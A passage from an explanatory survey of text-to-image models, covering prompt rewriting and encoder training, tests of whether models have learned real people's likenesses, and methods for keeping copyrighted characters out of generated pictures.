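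Qwen-Image-2.1's encoder, Qwen3-VL-8B, did have the knowledge, however. Abdulrahman and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-8B rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a small model with the older kind of encoder. On five other sets of such prompts, this raised the share of requirements that the pictures met from 37.7% to 46.3%. Qwen-Image-2.1 met only 42.0% on the same prompts. So the same language model helped more when it wrote out its answer for a weaker image model than when it only encoded the prompt for a newer one.

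The likely reason is that an encoder processes the prompt once and returns vectors for its words, without having to infer what the prompt implies. Even if those vectors contain the implied information in some form, the image network may not have learned to use it, because most training captions state directly what is in the picture.

### Turning a description into a name

Writing out the answer first avoids this problem. Take the prompt "the animal known for black-and-white fur and a love of bamboo". A system that rewrites prompts might process it as follows:

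1. A language model reads the prompt and looks for an animal that fits all of it. Zebras and badgers are black and white, but neither is known for eating bamboo, so the answer is the giant panda.
2. It writes a new prompt, such as "a giant panda sitting in a forest, eating bamboo".
3. The text encoder turns the new prompt into embeddings, which now include those of the word "panda".
4. The image network draws a panda from the name, as it learned to do from captions.

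The rewritten prompt may also include a fuller description, such as "a large, stocky bear with a white face and black ears". The description helps if the image network did not learn the name in training, and does little harm if it did.

For the whole process to work, the language model has to find the right name and the image model has to be able to draw it. Ignoring lucky mistakes, the chance of success is the product of the two:

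$$P(\text{right picture}\mid\text{description}) \approx P(\text{name}\mid\text{description})\times P(\text{right picture}\mid\text{name})$$

If the language model answers "panda" 98% of the time and the image model draws a panda from the name 97% of the time, the system succeeds about 95% of the time. For an obscure animal the figures might be 60% and 30%, which gives 18%. If the image model has never learned what something looks like, rewriting the prompt can help only by describing it.

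Most image models would draw a panda from "bamboo" and "black-and-white" without help, because those words probably appear in many captions of pandas. "The animal on the WWF logo" better shows what rewriting adds. Few captions of panda photographs mention the logo, so an image model given this phrase directly might draw a badge with some other animal on it. A language model can easily supply the name "panda".

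A unified model can write the intermediate reasoning itself, without a separate language model, as BAGEL did in Niu and colleagues' experiments. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UnifiedVisual*, built training data for this. They gave GPT-4 a real picture and its category, and had it write an instruction that describes the subject only indirectly, followed by the reasoning that leads to the picture. They trained a unified model called Anole on these and other kinds of examples. But they tested its pictures on MS-COCO and GenEval, two standard sets of prompts that say directly what to draw, so their results don't show how well it learned to identify an unnamed subject.

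### Training the encoder to do the rewriting

Using Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model of the same family, as a separate prompt rewriter made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium take 64% longer to generate each picture. Abdulrahman and colleagues therefore developed SUBTEXT, which trains the text encoder so that the original prompt has the effect of the rewritten one, and leaves the image network unchanged.

They had the large Qwen model rewrite about 65,600 prompts. Some 51,200 of these only needed more detail, and 14,400 required inference. During training, the image network draws from the plain prompt *p*. At each step, the same network also calculates which way it would have moved the picture if it had received the rewritten prompt *p*′. The training penalises the difference:

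$$L_{\text{vel}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v(z,E_{\theta}(p))-v(z,E_{\bar\theta}(p'))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here *z* is the unfinished picture, *v* is the direction in which the image network moves it, and *E*<sub>θ</sub> is the encoder in training. *E*<sub>θ̄</sub> is a slowly updated copy of that encoder. (The formula leaves out the noise level and the weights of the different steps.)

This was nearly enough for prompts that only needed more detail, where it achieved 93% of the rewriter's improvement. For prompts that required inference it achieved only 20%. Abdulrahman and colleagues suggest that the new content had no place of its own, since the encoder returns one vector for each word of the original prompt. They therefore added 96 extra positions, called slots, after the prompt. They trained the slots to resemble the embeddings of the words that the rewriter had added:

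$$L_{\text{set}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(1-\cos(s_{\pi(m)},t_m)\bigr)\right]$$

*M* is the number of added tokens, *t*<sub>m</sub> is the embedding of one of them, and *s*<sub>π(m)</sub> is the slot paired with it. An algorithm chooses the pairing with the smallest total mismatch, so the slots needn't follow the order of the rewritten sentence. For "a cherry tree in winter", the added words include "bare", "branches" and "snow".

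The table shows results for prompts that require inference. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of requirements met, averaged over five sets of prompts. The last three give WISE scores.

| Image model | Plain prompt | SUBTEXT | Rewritten prompt | WISE, plain | WISE, SUBTEXT | WISE, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 37.7 | 43.0 | 50.8 | 41.0 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
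| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 39.1 | 43.4 | 51.8 | 47.0 | 49.3 | 64.6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 40.1 | 44.8 | 53.4 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 70.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 47.4 | 52.8 | 61.8 | 49.6 | 60.4 | 77.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 42.0 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 49.0 | 67.9 | 81.6 |

SUBTEXT achieved between 34% and 58% of the rewriter's improvement on the five sets of prompts and added about 1% to the time per picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-schnell share a T5 encoder with the Medium model, so the researchers gave them the Medium model's trained encoder without any further training.

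A further test confirms that the slots matter. When the researchers combined the original encoder's vectors for the prompt with SUBTEXT's slots, FLUX.2-klein's score rose by 6.5 points, as much as with the whole trained encoder. When they used the trained encoder but took the slots from a different prompt, the score was 5.2 points below the original model's.

This is much better evidence about encoders than the Stable Diffusion 2.0 episode, because only the encoder changed here. With the same weights, the image network drew more of the intended content when it received different embeddings, so it could already draw that content, but the plain prompt had failed to call it up.

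The scores need careful interpretation, partly because a vision-language model judged the pictures against checklists. It agreed with the stronger GPT-6 Sol on 90% of the items. More importantly for comparing names with descriptions, the prompts leave out different kinds of information. "A cherry tree in winter" names its subject but omits how it looks, which is the reverse of the panda prompt. The averages therefore measure how well a model infers missing content of any kind, not how often it recovers a missing name.

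### Models in use at the end of 2026

There is good evidence that rewriting the prompt narrows the gap for FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2.1 when a description only implies its subject. Rewriting raised their WISE scores by 28 and 33 points, respectively. Without rewriting or SUBTEXT, both scored little better than the older models.

On eight sets of prompts that state everything directly, however, FLUX.2-klein met 85.3% of the requirements and FLUX.1-schnell met 73.9%. Black Forest Labs made both models, so the higher score is a fair sign of progress within one company's products, though the two differ in much more than their encoders. Qwen-Image-2.1 met 76.9%, or 86.2% with prompt rewriting.

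Neither result shows that a description now produces a particular character or person as reliably as a name does, because a picture can meet every requirement in a description of Mario and still show a different man with a moustache. In a more relevant test from March 2026, Hoag and colleagues found that names still worked much better than descriptions on average across a set of models that included commercial services such as GPT Image 1 and Nano Banana. The size of the gap is uncertain because of refusals and faulty descriptions.

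These services are also hard to study from outside. A user who types a description and gets the right character can't tell whether the image network responded to the description or a language model first replaced it with the name. For anyone studying what the image network has learned, the text that reached the encoder matters more than the text the user typed.

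## How to tell a learned likeness from an invented one

An image model will usually draw a convincing face for any personal name, whether or not it has learned what that person looks like. A plausible picture is therefore poor evidence of a learned likeness, and even a face that stays the same from one picture to the next can be misleading. A better test is to compare the pictures the model draws for that name with those it draws for other names.

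### What a model draws for a name it doesn't know

In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) distinguish "identity memorization", in which a model reproduces a real person's face, from "identity fabrication", in which it produces an invented face that suits the name. They generated faces with Stable Diffusion XL for unfamiliar names such as "Gertrude Schwartz" and "Mehmet Demir", then used a separate network to blend each name's faces into one. The individual faces varied, but the blends showed shared traits such as gender, race and age, which apparently came from the name.

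An unfamiliar word can also produce nearly the same picture as many unrelated prompts do. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) calls this picture a default image. The researchers tested Midjourney with 130 prompts that people might type but that the model had probably not learned: rare names such as "Kirk Kirkson", altered words, web addresses, Finnish and Tagalog words, abbreviations, and tokens known to make language models behave oddly. To find prompts that were rare or absent, they looked up each one in a search tool covering 5.8 billion captioned images.

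Midjourney made four images for each prompt. Two of the researchers sorted the 520 images by eye and found ten pictures that kept recurring. One, which they called "Lady-Birdhead", was a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

The pictures for all 130 prompts started from the same random noise, however, which probably made them more alike. When the researchers changed the noise, the same prompt gave a different default image that shared only some of the motifs. If a word gives the network almost no information, the network's estimates with and without the prompt will be nearly equal. Guidance then has little difference to amplify, and the noise may determine most of the picture.

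Simonen and colleagues also looked for default images in ordinary use. They collected 757,728 images that Midjourney users had made from 189,432 short prompts, mostly with random noise. They grouped images with similar CLIP embeddings, then discarded any group whose prompts shared a word or a meaning. This left 4,715 groups, containing about 4.8% of the images. Half of the groups had five images or fewer, and none of the ten pictures from the first experiment reappeared.

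Some of these groups may not be default images. The software that compared the prompts' meanings works mainly in English, but fewer than half of the prompts were in English, so it could have failed to match prompts that named the same thing in different languages. Midjourney is also a closed system that may change prompts before using them.

People don't always notice that a model has missed part of a prompt. The researchers took a prompt for a woman with a black raven on her head, replaced "raven" with the nonsense word "Greagoft", and showed 48 people the resulting image beside the original prompt. Satisfaction averaged 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for a different image made from an unaltered prompt and 2.6 for another with a more obvious mismatch. The exact scores mean little with only one image of each kind, but people can evidently be satisfied with a picture even if the model never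 received the key word.

### Made-up words with pictures of their own

Some unfamiliar words consistently produce the same subject, rather than a guess that changes each time or a default image. The best-known claim of this kind concerns DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image model, which often put garbled writing in its pictures. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, asked it for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and then used the garbled subtitles as prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They concluded that the model seemed to have a hidden vocabulary.

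The words were less reliable than the term "vocabulary" suggests. A longer phrase that supposedly meant "bugs" produced them only about half the time, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" sometimes produced flying insects. Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that finding dependable examples took a lot of experimentation. They did not count how many strings they tried, so it is hard to say how surprising the successes were.

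Bach (2022) accepted that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds but called the connection with the subtitles spurious, because DALL·E 2 produced different gibberish each time. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst quoted by Analytics India Magazine, also suspected that the result was due to chance. Among enough random strings, a few will probably give consistent pictures.

The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* noted that "Apoploe" resembles "Apodidae", the scientific name of a family of birds, and suggested that byte pair encoding may have split the gibberish into pieces that the model associated with birds. Daras and Dimakis suspected that the phrase's embedding was close to that of "bird". Outside researchers couldn't inspect DALL·E 2 to check, but neither explanation requires the phrase to have appeared in a training caption.

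In a similar case, the comedian Guy Kelly typed the made-up word "Crungus" into the image generator Craiyon in 2022 and repeatedly got a monstrous, hairy humanoid. According to Analytics Insight's *AI is Creating Digital Cryptids Back to Back!*, Kelly wanted to see whether plausible-sounding gibberish would give consistent results, and had no idea what a Crungus would look like.

Fraser attributes the creature to the word's sounds: "cr-" as in "crush", "-ung-" as in "dungeon", and "-us" as in the Latin names of species. But "Crungus" also looks a lot like "fungus". In Fraser's own experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pictures for "Crungus" were not perfectly consistent, while those for "mushroom" were.

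Fraser's experiment also shows how easily a tester can mistake a real word for an invented one. "Skogum" consistently produced forests, probably because *skog* is Swedish for "forest". Two strings that Fraser had generated at random as meaningless controls also gave perfectly consistent results, and both turned out to be real words. "Gopis" are the milkmaids devoted to the Hindu god Krishna, and "Coxen" is part of the name of an Australian parrot. A third control, "wtxmtb", gave equally consistent results, although Fraser found no meaning for it.

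### Whether the sound of a word matters

Most people match the made-up word "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one. In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) tested whether image models do the same. They built 324 "sharp" words, such as "kitaki", from letters like *k*, *t* and *i*, and 324 "round" words, such as "bodubo", from letters like *b*, *d* and *o*. They then put each word into a prompt for Stable Diffusion, such as "a 3D rendering of a kitaki shaped object".

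The researchers scored the pictures by finding the direction in CLIP's embedding space that separates adjectives like "spiky" from adjectives like "plump", then measuring how far each word's pictures lay along it. The AUC was 0.74, meaning a randomly chosen sharp word had a 74% chance of scoring as sharper than a randomly chosen round one, compared with 50% for guessing. The embeddings of the words themselves, without pictures, gave an AUC of 0.77.

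The effect is weak for most words. When people tried to match pairs of pictures with the words that had produced them, they were right 73% of the time for "kiki" and "bouba" but only 55% of the time for other word pairs (chance was 50%).

Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, found no consistent effect when they tested two versions of CLIP in a way closer to the experiments on people. They used pairs of shapes that differed only in whether their outlines were curved or jagged. Both versions matched the shapes with real adjectives about 80% of the time, but could not reliably match them with made-up words. They also cite a Japanese replication of Alper and Averbuch-Elor's experiment that did not find the expected pattern, even though Japanese speakers show the effect strongly. In Japanese, *p* is common in words for plump things,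 such as *pocha-pocha* ("chubby").

Together these results suggest that models learn how similarly spelled words are used in their training language, not what the words sound like. A made-up word can then pick up a faint, or occasionally strong, association from the real words it resembles.

Consistent pictures of a named person don't prove that the model trained on captions containing that person's full name. Simonen and colleagues note that "donald" alone may bring up Donald Trump in Midjourney, so prompts naming an unknown Donald could consistently produce Trump's face.

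### Comparing real names with near misses

*NAMESAKES* deals with this problem by using other names for comparison. Alper and colleagues took 1,269 public figures from the English Wikipedia, from the very famous to the obscure, and paired each name with a similar one that probably belongs to nobody well known. They replaced each part of the name with the most similarly spelled alternative that had the same first letter, drawn from a large pool of real names. "Jodie Foster" became "Jolie Fuster", and "Idris Elba" became "Idrus Elga". Unlike the random misspellings that He and colleagues tested, these still look like names, so a model will usually draw a face for them.

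The researchers generated four pictures for each name with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), its faster version SDXL-Turbo, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-schnell. Face-recognition software turned each face into an embedding of length 1. The test uses two measures, and neither needs a photograph of the person.

One is the spread of the faces generated for a single name:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2$$

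Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of one face, *ē* is the average of the embeddings and *k* is the number of faces. Because the embeddings have length 1, the formula simplifies to 1 − ‖*ē*‖². With four faces, ‖*ē*‖² is the average of 16 products. Four of these compare a face with itself and equal 1, and the other 12 compare different faces. If the average similarity between different faces is *s*, then

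$$\delta = 1-\frac{4+12s}{16}=0.75\,(1-s)$$

Four identical faces have a spread of zero. An average similarity of 0.6 gives a spread of 0.3, and an average similarity of 0.2 gives a spread of 0.6. In SDXL, the faces generated from altered names had an average spread of 0.58, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.23.

The spread alone can't distinguish a learned face from a default one, since both may be consistent. The second measure therefore compares a name's average face with the average faces for other names and takes the closest match:

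$$s_{\text{cen}}=\max_{\hat e'}\;\hat e\cdot\hat e'$$

In this formula, *ê* is the name's average embedding, rescaled to length 1, and *ê*′ is the same average for another name, also rescaled. The model should seldom give other people a face it learned for one person, but a generic face should closely resemble the faces it produces for many other names. A low spread combined with a low resemblance to the faces for other names suggests a learned likeness.

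### How well the test works

Alper and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the two measures and tested it on names they had not used for fitting. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random real name as more "learned" than a random altered one. The researchers also measured how closely the generated faces resembled photographs of the real people. The last column gives the share of the variation in this likeness that the two measures predicted.

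| Image model | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half | Variation in likeness predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 58% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 44% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 35% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 33% |

In SDXL, the test was right about 90% of the time for the more famous half, which is accurate enough to survey many names but not to settle a dispute about one person.

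A perfect AUC for all names would be a bad sign, because no model has learned all 1,269 people. For the least famous tenth, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, about what guessing would give, as it should be if the models had never learned those faces.

Altered names such as "Shreyans Talmage" and "Davud Mickley Evins" look odder than real ones. The SDXL models failed to draw a detectable face for altered names more often than for real ones, and the altered names had a slightly higher spread than names made by shuffling ordinary first and last names (0.58 compared with 0.55). The test may therefore be a little easier than distinguishing a celebrity from an ordinary unknown person. But if oddness explained most of the result, the obscure real names should also have been easy to tell from their altered versions, and they were not.

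The models generally produced better likenesses of more famous people. The correlation between fame and likeness ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the model, so fame accounts for only about 13% to 28% of the variation. Alper and colleagues measured fame by Wikipedia page views on 1 January 2026, after all four models had been trained, so someone who became famous in 2025 would count as famous even if they were not common in the training data. Verma and colleagues based their imitation threshold on a more direct measure, the number of captioned pictures of a person in the training data, but counting them requires access to the data.

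Using two pictures per name instead of four lowered the share of variation predicted for SDXL from 58% to 49%. In SDXL-Turbo, the prompt "portrait of the person" worked about as well as the standard "a picture of the person", but "the person" followed by the name did worse, partly because it produced fewer usable faces.

### Why FLUX draws celebrities less well

The two SDXL models generally produced closer likenesses than the two FLUX models. For the celebrity Casey Wilson, the average similarity to her photograph was above 0.37 in both SDXL models and below 0.07 in both FLUX models, which drew generic faces.

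By itself, the spread predicted 55% of the variation in likeness for SDXL, but only 22% for FLUX.1-dev and 14% for FLUX.1-schnell. Alper and colleagues suggest that FLUX models produce less varied pictures in general. If a model draws similar faces whatever the name, a consistent face is weak evidence that it has learned that person's likeness.

FLUX.1-dev still distinguished famous names from altered ones better than SDXL-Turbo did, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with 0.84. It may therefore respond distinctively to a famous name without drawing the person accurately. A positive result suggests that the model associates the name with a particular face, but confirming whose face it is requires comparing the image with a photograph.

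Nobody outside Black Forest Labs knows why FLUX's likenesses are weak. Alper and colleagues mention speculation among users that the company replaced the original captions or removed people's names from them. For *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, Greenberg (2025) worked out the design of FLUX.1 from its source code because the company had published no official technical documentation of its architecture or training. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) lists synthetic data among the sources for the FLUX family and mentions "deidentification" as a way to limit personal data. Deidentification could include removing names from captions, but the company doesn't say it did this for FLUX.1.

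The settings may also have contributed. Alper and colleagues ran FLUX.1-schnell with a single denoising step and FLUX.1-dev at reduced numerical precision to save computing power. They did not test whether slower settings would improve the likenesses.

### Uneven accuracy across groups

The test works better for some groups than for others. In FLUX.1-dev, the two measures predicted 44% of the variation in likeness for men but only 15% for women. In SDXL, they predicted 60% for White people and 39% for Black people. Alper and colleagues classified 938 of the 1,269 people as White and only 73 as Black, and there were about three men for every two women.

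Separating real names from altered ones gave a different pattern. SDXL's AUC was 0.96 for Black people, 0.86 for White people and 0.77 for Asian people. The figure for Black people comes from only 53 pairs of names, and the researchers cannot fully explain the difference.

One likely cause is the face-recognition software, which supplies both the measures and the score they are supposed to predict. To check the software, Alper and colleagues asked people to compare SDXL's pictures of 100 celebrities with photographs of them. The correlation between the software's scores and people's ratings was 0.56 overall, but it was 0.74 for White celebrities, 0.44 for Black celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities. It was also higher for men (0.65) than for women (0.47). These groups are small, but the differences are large enough that an auditor should have people look at the pictures before telling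 someone that a model hasn't learned their face.

### What a negative result means

If the test finds nothing, the name probably doesn't call up the person's face in that model, at least with that prompt. The training data may still have contained pictures of the person, and the model may still be able to draw that person.

The model may still produce the face from other words, such as another spelling of the name, as with Thandiwe Newton, or the person's office, as with Jair Bolsonaro. A shared name can also make it hard to tell whether a model has learned a face. "Michael Jordan" is both a basketball player and a well-known machine-learning researcher, and a model that draws the player for that name may or may not have learned the researcher's face.

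Someone who wants to know whether a model can produce their likeness should try their usual name, their other names, their roles and a description, and compare the results with a photograph. Even if none of the images matches, a different prompt might still produce their likeness.

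## Whether blocking or erasing a name removes the concept

Blocking a name makes a character, person or style harder to produce, but the concept stays in the model. Even concept erasure, which changes the model itself, often works much better against prompts that use the name than against prompts that describe the concept.

Developers have three main ways to stop a model from drawing something:

- **Refusing or rewriting prompts** changes the text before it reaches the image model.
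- **Steering** changes the sampling, usually with a negative prompt, so that the picture moves away from the concept. The model's weights stay the same.
- **Concept erasure** changes the weights so that the model no longer draws the concept.

A service that won't draw Mario when asked by name may use any of these methods, so a refusal doesn't show whether its image model has learned what he looks like.

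### Rules about words and rules about pictures

Some policies also target words. Adobe Stock sells pictures made by outside contributors. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars contributors from putting the names of artists, real people, fictional characters or creative works in AI prompts, titles or keywords. It also bars phrases such as "in the style of". Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* allow prompts that refer to people or property if the contributor has the legal right, for example through a signed release.

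The prompt "videogame, plumber" contains no forbidden name, so it would comply with the naming rule even if it produced Mario. The picture could still break Adobe's separate rule that contributors must guarantee their work doesn't infringe anyone's rights. According to AI Business' *Adobe to Offer AI-Generated Stock Images*, an earlier Adobe policy addressed this problem more directly by banning the use of AI tools with serious known flaws, such as producing identifiable people or property from generic prompts.

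Copyright liability depends mainly on the picture rather than the prompt. He et al. note that courts in many countries ask whether two characters are substantially similar, and warn that users may be liable even if they produced a character by accident with generic words. They cite a Chinese court that held an image service liable for generating Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (Sarna, Li and von Gablenz, 2025) reports that a US judge ruled in August 2024 that artists could proceed with copyright claims over AI image generators.

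Copyright infringement can also depend on small visual details. The copyright on the earliest Mickey Mouse, who wore no gloves, expired before the copyright on later versions with white gloves. For a time, a picture of Mickey could therefore have infringed because it included the gloves, whatever the prompt said.

### Rewriting the prompt

He and colleagues tested rewriting and negative prompts on the 50 characters of CopyCat. To imitate DALL·E 3's safeguards, they had GPT-4 turn each name into a prompt of about 60 words, with instructions to describe a different character. They ran each combination three times on Playground v2.5. The table gives the average number of characters detected, out of 50:

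| Negative prompt | Name as the prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" and ten associated keywords | 23.3 | 7.0 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The character's name and ten associated keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting alone removed about half of the characters. It may have failed for the rest because it often replaced the name with a fairly accurate description. The rewritten prompt for Mario asked for a man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls.

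The failed rewrites also contained more of the words that often appear in captions with the character's name. They included an average of 0.67 of the top five such keywords from LAION, compared with 0.39 for successful rewrites. Among 100 rewrites for each character, those with embeddings closest to the name's produced 20 characters, while the most distant produced 12. A good rewrite therefore has to avoid the character's distinctive features as well as the name.

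### Steering away from the name

Negative prompts did much less when the name remained in the main prompt. The guidance formula suggests why. If the prompt and the negative prompt are both "Mario", the two estimates are identical:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=(1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c)-w\,\epsilon(z,c)=\epsilon(z,c)$$

The negative prompt cancels the guidance but leaves the ordinary estimate for "Mario", so his name still influences the image, though less strongly. This may be why using the name as a negative prompt reduced the count only from 30 to 24. Rewriting removes the name from the main prompt, so the negative prompt no longer has to counteract it.

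Combining the two worked on other models too. With the name and ten keywords as the negative prompt, the count fell from 33.0 to 1.7 for Stable Diffusion XL, from 33.7 to 2.0 for DeepFloyd IF and from 24.7 to 4.7 for PixArt-α. It fell less for the video model VideoFusion, from 28.3 to 11.3. The pictures generally still showed the right kind of thing, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey Mouse.

The most informative test for comparing names with descriptions used the name only as a negative prompt. He and colleagues gave Playground v2.5 a description or a list of keywords and steered it away from the character's name:

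| Main prompt | No negative prompt | Name as the negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Description of about 60 words | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| 5 keywords from LAION captions | 19.7 | 12.3 |
| 10 "curated" keywords | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| 20 "curated" keywords | 28.0 | 20.7 |
| 50 "curated" keywords | 29.7 | 16.0 |

Subtracting the effect of the name halved the number of characters that descriptions produced, even though the descriptions didn't contain the name. Subtracting the effect of the ten keywords, without the name, reduced the number of characters that name prompts produced from 30 to 23. Names and descriptions seem to lead to overlapping representations inside the model, because subtracting the effect of one should have done little to the other if they affected the image network in unrelated ways.

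But the overlap doesn't have to come from a single stored "Mario" that both kinds of prompt retrieve. Steering away from his name probably also steers the model away from red caps and moustaches, which would spoil a likeness assembled from those parts. A useful control would be a negative prompt naming a different character. If that reduced the count just as much, the negative prompt might only be disrupting the image in general.

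This kind of steering also requires identifying which character to avoid. He et al. assumed the character had been identified, but separately tested whether a language model could detect prompts resembling any copyrighted character. The model correctly flagged 93.7% of 200 character descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of 200 ordinary prompts.

The false alarms would matter more in real use. If one prompt in 100 described a character, out of 10,000 prompts the system would correctly flag about 94 and wrongly flag about 329. A wrong flag does little harm if it only adds a negative prompt, but it would be a nuisance if it made the service refuse the request.

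### Results with human judges

Sarna and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same 50 characters and human judges. Their rewriting was simpler. It replaced the name with ten keywords, such as "red hat", "mustache" and "blue overalls" for Mario. The table shows the share of characters that the judges considered infringing:

| Safeguard | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
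| None | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Name replaced with keywords | 12% | 38% | 32% |
| Name as a negative prompt | 12% | 16% | 44% |
| Both | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The combination again worked best. With only 50 characters, though, a difference of two percentage points is a single character.

Negative prompts had more effect here than in CopyCat when the name stayed in the main prompt. One possible reason is that the main prompt also contained the general words "Generate an image using the character description". If the negative prompt cancelled most of the effect of the name, guidance would have strengthened those words instead. That would fit the fact that some of the pictures contained only a blank background, which doesn't infringe copyright but isn't useful.

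Sarna and colleagues also added an instruction to make an original character legally distinct from the copyrighted one. This instruction alone cut the rate from 68% to 6% for Stable Diffusion 2, but only from 78% to 72% for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 66% to 60% for PixArt. Such an instruction isn't a reliable safeguard while the name remains in the prompt.

### Choosing the most typical picture

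*PREGen* goes further by generating many pictures and keeping the most ordinary one. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model rewrites the user's prompt without the name or other references to the character.
2. It writes 20 variations of the new prompt.
3. The image model draws a picture from each, with the character's name and five associated keywords as the negative prompt.
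4. The system compares the pictures' CLIP embeddings and returns the one that is closest to the others on average.

For *n* pictures *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>n</sub>, with *d* as the distance between two embeddings, the choice is

$$y_{\text{generic}}=\arg\min_{y_i}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

If one of the 20 pictures shows Mario and the other 19 show various men with moustaches, the picture of Mario will probably be far from the average and the system will discard it.

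Chiba-Okabe and Su compared PREGen with the combination of rewriting and negative prompts, again on CopyCat's 50 characters:

| Image model and original prompt | No safeguard | Rewriting and negative prompt | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5, name | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| PixArt-α, name | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, name | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Playground v2.5, description | 13.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
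| PixArt-α, description | 13.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, description | 13.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

When users typed a name, PREGen at least halved the number of characters that still appeared after the simpler method. When they typed a description, the simpler method had already removed nearly all the characters, so PREGen could add little. PREGen also has to generate 20 images to return one.

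The method can fail when a general phrase is strongly associated with a character. "Italian plumber" seems to bring up Mario so often that he may be the most typical result. If 15 of the 20 pictures showed him, the system would probably choose one of those. PREGen uses varied rewrites to make this less likely, but it still works only if the character is unusual among the pictures.

### What concept erasure changes

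All the methods so far leave the image model as it was, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without them. Erasure avoids this by changing the weights. One family of methods edits the matrices that turn text embeddings into the keys and values of cross-attention. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, give the general form, shown here for one concept:

$$\min_{W'}\;\lVert W'\tau(c_e)-W\tau(c_a)\rVert^2+\sum_{c_p}\lVert W'\tau(c_p)-W\tau(c_p)\rVert^2$$

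*W* is the original matrix and *W*′ the edited one. The first term makes the erased concept's name, *c*<sub>e</sub>, act like a neutral phrase, *c*<sub>a</sub>, so "Mario" might have the same effect as "a man". The second term preserves the effect of other concepts, *c*<sub>p</sub>.

The formula does not include descriptions of Mario, so the edit affects a description only to the extent that its embedding resembles the name's. Suppose the description's embedding were 0.4 times the name's embedding plus a remainder that the edit leaves unchanged. Because matrix multiplication is linear, the edit would change the description's effect only 40% as much as the name's. The second term might even protect the description if the developers had chosen to preserve words like "moustache" and "cap". This is consistent with the earlier finding by Basu and colleagues that Van Gogh's style could survive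 an edit to his name.

### Testing erasure with descriptions

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested how far erasure extends beyond the name. Their benchmark covers 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. For each concept they used several kinds of prompt:

- the name, such as "cat"
- the name with a word attached, such as "cutecat"
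- a variant, such as "kitten" (though not for celebrities or art styles)
- five short descriptions and five long ones, written by ChatGPT without the name.

They generated 30 images per prompt and used image classifiers to check for the concept. Four of the five erasure methods, known as CA, ESD, UCE and MACE, started from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The benchmark reports how often the concept was absent, but the table below reverses those figures to show how often the model still drew it:

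| Concept and prompt | Unmodified model | CA | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, name | 94.3% | 83.5% | 10.3% | 17.4% | 1.4% |
| Object, short description | 70.7% | 74.3% | 32.4% | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Object, long description | 76.8% | 78.8% | 38.3% | 26.2% | 29.5% |
| Celebrity, name | 89.7% | 29.0% | 3.2% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Celebrity, short description | 4.0% | 9.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
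| Celebrity, long description | 7.5% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Art style, name | 67.8% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Art style, short description | 18.6% | 13.5% | 6.5% | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| Art style, long description | 10.9% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| Logo, name | 42.7% | 27.3% | 9.9% | 6.4% | 10.2% |
| Logo, short description | 20.0% | 19.6% | 14.7% | 13.8% | 13.1% |
| Logo, long description | 15.8% | 17.6% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |

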